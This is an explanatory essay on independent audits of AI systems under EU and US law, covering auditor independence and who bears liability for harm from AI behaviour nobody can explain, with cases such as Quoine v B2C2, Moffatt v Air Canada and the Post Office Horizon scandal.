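The EU's Digital Services Act covers a much wider range of conduct, such as how platforms handle complaints, protect children and recommend posts. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the provisions, lists the three permitted opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific remedies. The European Commission considers these audits an important tool of supervision and has adopted detailed rules for them.

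Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. They gave no opinion on the systems that are hardest to explain. In its report on YouTube, quoted in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), EY declined to give an opinion "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. One of EY's reasons was that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, which Holznagel considers a reason to examine them. EY did inspect the code of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that its main parameters matched those YouTube had published. This is a useful check on YouTube's disclosure, but it does not show what the system recommends to particular users, such as 13-year-olds.

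Auditors also declined to judge duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the duties most in doubt received the least scrutiny. For Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions, saying that the Commission might hold contrary evidence. EY could have given an opinion limited to the evidence it had seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

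Where the law is vague, EY generally used the platform's own definition. EY's contract left such interpretations to Meta, Facebook's owner. Facebook had defined a "timely" response to a complaint as one within 72 hours, so the audit tested whether Facebook met its own standard.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It reached conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and it gave the only negative opinions on risk management in the first round. X declined to carry out its recommendations on those duties and hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. The law would not have stopped X from changing auditors to get a more lenient one, but the change does not prove that X did so, and some EU audit rules require firms to rotate auditors.

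KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that in the second round of audits, 79% of opinions on individual duties were positive and only 6% negative. Yet 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, because failing one duty is normally enough. Auditors also treated the European Commission's investigations inconsistently. X received a negative overall opinion because of them, despite having no negative opinion on any single duty, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it is not a neutral observer.

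The third round of reports is now coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Unlike X, Pornhub kept its critical auditor, but it did not change the practice the auditor criticised. Auditors can only recommend changes, and the Commission has to enforce them.

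The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will also need yearly audits. If its auditor also gives no opinion on algorithmic systems, the audit will leave out most of the product.

### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act relies less on outside assessors. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who does the assessment. An outside assessor is normally a *notified body*, an organisation approved by a national authority.

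| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring and most other listed high-risk uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards, otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | A notified body, as part of the existing approval |

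A New York employer needs an outside audit of a hiring tool that the supplier could certify by itself in the EU. The European assessment covers much more, including data quality, documentation and human oversight, but no independent party has to confirm the result.

When a notified body takes part, it can examine the training data and, if other checks prove insufficient, demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. The high-risk duties have not started, so nobody yet knows how strictly notified bodies will use these powers.

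### Auditing a developer as an organisation

All these audits examine one product or service at a time. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of the most advanced AI developers examine the whole company. A favourable report on a public chatbot could be correct and still mislead if the company runs a riskier model internally, gives one customer a version with fewer safeguards, or stores its weights insecurely. In the Hugging Face incident, six months after the proposal, for example, most of the agents ran on an internal model. Auditors would also look at how the company makes safety decisions and how it uses its computing hardware, since unexplained use could be a sign of an undisclosed training run.

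The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports:

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries to one system and some internal information | Obvious faults in that system | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to internals, internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results in the areas sampled | By mid-2026, with investment |
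| AAL-3 | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They put the rough cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Leading developers can afford this. Fraud is a larger problem than cost, because audits at the two lower levels are unlikely to detect it and a company that lied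 to its auditor could well pass.

Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. For example, a finding from tests of a model without web access would lapse once the company switched web access on. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and monitor settings automatically. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, an employer can rely on an audit for a year. If the report gives no version number, readers may not be able to tell whether the tool has changed since the audit.

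### American audit bills

A growing number of American policymakers, companies and advocates want independent assessments, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), but Congress has not yet required them. The most ambitious attempt, described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), is the Great American AI Act of June 2026. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, but House Democrats rejected it within hours.

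In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger one. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors come from both parties, and CBS News reports that OpenAI supports it (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

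Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits starting in 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition describes state laws as the groundwork for auditors who would work much like accounting firms.

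### Who pays the auditor

Under all three laws now in force, the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if the client never asks for it.

Accountants have long faced this conflict. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, while earning slightly more from it in consulting and other fees than in audit fees. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and required lead audit partners to rotate every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

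Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and UL Solutions, and could gain business from compulsory audits, though the proposed restrictions would bind those organisations too.

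Good experimental evidence supports changing how auditors are paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator to assign auditors to factories at random, pay them from a central fund, and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of payment may explain only part of the improvement. A judgement about a company's safety culture is also harder to recheck than a pollution reading, which an inspector can repeat with a second instrument.

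Independent funding would not be enough to make auditors independent if developers could still choose which ones to admit. The researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry took no payment, but METR's need for goodwill still affected their drafting. A regulator that wanted independent auditors would have to assign them as well as arrange their pay.

### Standards and people

Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* for compulsory audits under government oversight, and they regard the lack of accepted standards as a weakness of current practice. They want auditors to examine a system's data, model and deployment. In their example, customers in some districts complain about high insurance premiums. An auditor confirms the pattern with test applications, then uses inside access to trace it to old accident data.

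Even a simple formula needs a detailed standard. An auditor who divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate can't get an impact ratio above 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of New York's audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Standards for whether a company has adequately reduced the risk of losing control of a model will be much harder to write. If regulators wait for perfect standards, developers will keep choosing their own tests. It seems better to begin with narrow claims that an auditor can check, such as whether the model tested is the one customers use.

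Qualified auditors are also scarce. Only 11 known auditors produced the 44 New York reports. If Congress required AAL-2 audits twice a year, and each took several months, every large developer would have auditors at work almost continuously. Strict independence rules would shrink the supply further, because many people who understand these models have recently worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for subjects such as security, which would help if those specialists met the same rules.

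### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can create unearned trust, and New York's experience fits that warning. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. One auditor said tools had "passed" despite lacking demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

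But researchers could discover these faults only because the law made employers publish something. FTI's criticisms of X also remain public, even though X has changed auditors. Abolishing weak audits would end the false reassurance they give, but it would also remove this evidence.

Lawmakers could reduce the false comfort by making auditors state prominently what they did not test. EY disclosed on page 7 of its report, under the heading "Inherent limitations", that it gave no opinion on YouTube's algorithmic systems. That statement should have been on the first page, next to the overall opinion.

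## Who is answerable when behaviour stays unexplained

Even a thorough audit will not prevent every failure, and somebody has to bear the loss when one happens. With an ordinary machine, people usually decide who that is by finding out what went wrong. If a ladder breaks because of a bad weld, the maker pays, but if it slips because its owner stood it on ice, the owner bears the loss. This method doesn't work when nobody can explain why a system failed.

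### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave and passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This arrangement no longer works when a machine keeps learning during use, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither of them chose.

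In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can truthfully reply that the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The system had not malfunctioned, because it learns by trial and error and so must make some errors. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

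The usual reply to the claim that nobody is responsible for a system's unexplained behaviour is that somebody chose to install the system. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity. People are also responsible for risks whose results they cannot control. The owner of a guard dog can't predict whom it will bite, but he chose to keep it and decided how high to build the fence. Likewise, a bank chooses to use a model it cannot explain and decides how much money the model may lend.

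Matthias partly anticipated this. He accepted that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but distinguished this from responsibility for what the lifts did. The distinction matters for blame, because it would be harsh to condemn a bank's staff if they tested a model carefully and limited its use, but it still harmed a customer in a way nobody foresaw. It matters less for compensation, because the law often makes firms pay for harm that was not their fault. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. His argument is also weaker for models that stop learning before release, as most commercial credit models do, because the supplier can test the same version that customers will use.

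The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite danger, that people will find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

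Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Federal investigators faulted the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and also Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been inattentive, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but Uber had given her a job that people are bad at, watching a car drive itself for hours. British regulators avoided the mistake of punishing only the individual when they fined Citigroup for its controls, although a trader had clicked through the warnings.

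### Two programs and a price of 10 bitcoin

Contract law often depends on what the parties knew or intended, which is a problem when programs make the contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered 13 trades that programs had made on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange.

In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the standing orders on its exchange. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 had offered the ether at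 that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2's program had worked as intended. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of it, had set 10 as a fallback so that the program would have a price even if nobody else was offering to sell.

Quoine relied mainly on the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, under which a court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority asked what the programmer, Boonen, had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine might have won if Boonen had set the price of 10 to exploit a mistaken buyer, expecting that nobody else would accept it, or if B2C2 had discovered the fault and let the program run in order to profit. But the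 trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and the appeal judges saw no reason to disagree. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

The majority's reasoning depended on the program being *deterministic*, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, and they added that it could not develop its own responses to new conditions. A trained network with fixed weights is also deterministic, but it arguably can develop such responses, so it is unclear whether the court's approach would apply to it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* examines whose state of mind should count when a non-deterministic AI makes the contract and no person takes part.

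Boonen could explain in court why he had chosen a price of 10. If a trained model had arrived at that price, nobody at B2C2 would have had a reason for it, and Quoine would have found it even harder to prove a bad one. A rule based on the programmer's knowledge could therefore favour firms that know little about their own programs. The Singapore Court of Appeal partly guards against this by treating deliberate blindness as actual knowledge. A firm that ignored repeated alerts about absurd prices could still lose, though one that had never set up alerts might not.

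One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he thought a court could set a contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person. This test suits opaque programs better, because a judge can apply it to the price without examining anyone's reasons for it. But it would make traders less sure that a completed trade was final. The majority objected that both sides had chosen to trade without a person reviewing each deal, and that a court should not add a review afterwards.

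### An airline and its chatbot

Customers who rely on a firm's AI system may have an easier case. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. When he did, Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow claims after the trip. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said.

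A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal did not need any to reach its decision.

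The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves firms a possible defence. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so an airline with good test results might have won. The customer also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, he would have depended on the airline's records.

### The presumption that a computer works

The most serious British example of such dependence is the Post Office scandal. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. Horizon had shown money missing from branch accounts, and the defendants often could not explain the shortfall.

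Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Defendants prosecuted using records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, therefore needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Before her trial in 2010, Seema Misra asked repeatedly for more data about Horizon's faults. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, after a civil case had revealed Fujitsu's log of known errors. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

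A reliable system can produce unreliable evidence when prosecutors select only the cases where it reports a problem. Suppose software keeps correct accounts at 9,995 of 10,000 branches in one month and shows false shortfalls at the other five. If theft causes real shortfalls at five of the 9,995, the software is 99.95% reliable, yet half of the shortfalls it reports are false.

The presumption is even less suitable for learned models. An accounting program works properly if the sums are right, but a credit model may badly misjudge an applicant while running exactly as its supplier built it. The absence of a malfunction is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

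In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested excluding routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from any change. That seems sensible, since a drunk driver could otherwise delay his trial by demanding the breathalyser's source code. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had earlier proposed a two-stage approach. A party relying on a computer's records would first disclose basic documents, such as lists of the system's known errors and changes. If these were missing or revealed problems, that party would have to prove that the computer's records were reliable. The owner of an opaque model could meet the first stage without explaining the model, if it had kept the documents.

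### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does more to help the party with less information. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

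Suppose a heating controller that learns its users' habits overheats the water in a flat and scalds a tenant. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as hospital records and a temperature reading, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the controller was defective. The court must also presume this if she shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

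The manufacturer might instead hand over a million lines of logs and a neural network. If technical complexity still made it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove her case, but she showed that the defect, the causal link or both were likely, the court would have to presume whatever she had shown to be likely. According to the directive's preamble, she need not explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

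How much it helps claimants to show only that a defect is likely, rather than prove it, depends on how certain courts normally need to be. In English civil cases, a claimant wins if her account is more likely than not, so the difference would be small. Courts in some EU countries, including Germany, normally want to be much more certain than that, so the presumption should help claimants more there.

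The preamble also contradicts Matthias's conclusion for the cases it covers. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Suppliers of opaque models may try to use it, but it should often fail, because testers can discover that a model behaves dangerously even if they cannot explain why.

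The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, so most harms in finance, such as a refused loan, a trading loss or an inflated rent, would not qualify. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some discrimination claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A refused applicant in the EU has a right to an explanation of the decision but no comparable help in proving that the model wronged her.

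### Making a named manager responsible

Under Britain's *senior managers regime*, each important area of a financial firm has a named manager who answers for it personally. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it has to prove that the manager did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

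A case about ordinary software suggests how accountability could work for AI. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost proper access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It faulted him for relying on the main supplier's assurances without making sure that the supplier and its subcontractors were ready. The regulator did not have to show that he should have understood the code. The decision should worry managers whose firms rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about the AI they buy.

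It isn't always clear which manager is responsible. DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* reports that the FCA places technology, including AI, under the heads of operations and risk at larger firms, but also expects every senior manager to control the use of AI in their own area. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that a manager could escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk. Sharing responsibility this way makes it harder to leave AI to the technology department, but each manager may assume that another is checking the model.

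The FCA asked Sheldon Mills to review how advanced AI would affect financial services for consumers. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, published in July, describes five roles that people can have as AI takes on more of the work:

| Role | What the person does | How well the senior managers regime works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uses AI as a tool | Effectively |
| Collaborator | Works alongside AI | Effectively |
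| Consultant | Decides after AI recommends | Effectively, if people challenge the output |
| Approver | Authorises what AI has prepared | With more difficulty |
| Observer | Monitors AI that acts within set limits | Under strain |

At the last two levels, Mills thinks the regulator may be unable to identify a person responsible for what an AI system does. This resembles Matthias's gap, but it is partly a problem of evidence. The firm still has a named manager, who may find it hard to show that she had meaningful control. Mills also sees an advantage in holding managers personally responsible, because a firm might treat a fine as a cost of growth, while its managers have their own careers to protect.

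No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the basic model of accountability, but many wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps. Lawyers had already raised that question in January, as Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*. The industry group TheCityUK reports in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some members would like worked examples, while others want clarification only for clearly defined problems that evidence supports. Mills recommended that the FCA keep clarifying how its rules apply, but did not define reasonable steps. The law firm CMS, in its client summary *The Mills Review*, says it is an open question how they apply.

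In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed with examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its work with firms testing AI. The next month the lawyer David Rundle objected in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA has a reason to avoid a fixed list, since managers might complete it and ignore a danger it left out. But managers cannot easily prepare for a standard that they will learn only from an enforcement case. The FCA could reduce the uncertainty by naming a few minimum steps that managers can take without an explanation of the model, such as setting a limit on losses, seeing the results of independent tests, and recording what they did about each serious warning.

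### Whether a person should approve every action

Many firms' first answer is to have a member of staff approve what the AI proposes. The basic difficulty is that nobody would need the machines if every one of them could have an expert to check it. Matthias pointed this out in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses cancer where no specialist is available.

If an AI agent makes 10,000 payments a day, checking each one for 30 seconds would take more than 83 hours, or the full working day of about ten people. If only one payment in 1,000 is wrong, those people would probably stop looking closely. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He warned that such policies can also give governments an excuse to use flawed algorithms. An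 approver who cannot see why the AI chose a payment is especially badly placed to judge it, but is also the obvious person to blame if it goes wrong, as Elish feared.

Regulators increasingly share these doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered retaining overall accountability more important. Breeden said that more sophisticated accountability arrangements might be needed, and listed liability for agents' erroneous or fraudulent payments among the biggest unresolved issues.

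The law firm Freshfields notes that the Financial Stability Board's consultation distinguished six forms of human oversight. They range from approving every decision, through reviewing exceptions, to general command of the system, and include kill switches and ways for people to contest a result. For payments, reviewing exceptions is probably the best use of staff time. A firm could require approval only for large payments and payments to new bank accounts. That might leave 50 payments to review each day instead of 10,000, so a person could spend several minutes on each and telephone the recipient. The firm would still miss errors in payments that its rules did not select, so it would also need to check a random sample of those.

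This arrangement also assigns responsibility better. The reviewer answers for the 50 payments she saw, and the senior manager answers for the decision to let the other 9,950 through without review.

### Contracts and insurance

Firms can agree in advance who will bear a loss that nobody can explain. Quoine tried to rely on a website notice warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found no such right in the contract, which described completed orders as irreversible. A clear and binding clause could have settled the dispute without any inquiry into Boonen's state of mind. American exchanges used a similar power in 2010 to cancel the most extreme trades of the flash crash.

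Contracts for AI systems usually favour the supplier. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If a lender pays £200,000 a year for a credit model and loses £3 million because the model underestimates defaults, it might recover at most £200,000, and only if the supplier broke the contract. Some large AI companies promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but they seldom promise that the output will be correct. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small lender usually has to accept the standard ones.

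Contracts can shift only some responsibility. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. A British bank that outsources a decision remains responsible to its regulator, whatever its supplier has agreed to pay.

Insurance can spread the remaining losses. Matthias mentioned it as one of the ways society pays for accidents that are nobody's fault. An insurer that can estimate how often a model fails, and at what cost, doesn't need to know why. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy relies on measured performance, so it suits opaque models. But if a chatbot gave wrong answers 5% of the time when the insurer first tested it and still does, the policy may not cover the firm's losses.

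Other insurers have pulled back, and since January 2026 standard wording has been available that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. They have good reason to worry about many customers using the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing £1 million. It should expect to pay about £10 million a year, and if the failures are independent, its annual payouts will exceed £18 million less than once in a century. If all 1,000 firms use one supplier's model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay £1 billion.

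A firm can insure against some of the claims that follow a failure, but FCA rules prohibit insurance against the FCA's fines. They also prohibit a firm from paying an employee's fine, so a senior manager fined for not taking reasonable steps has to pay the fine herself.
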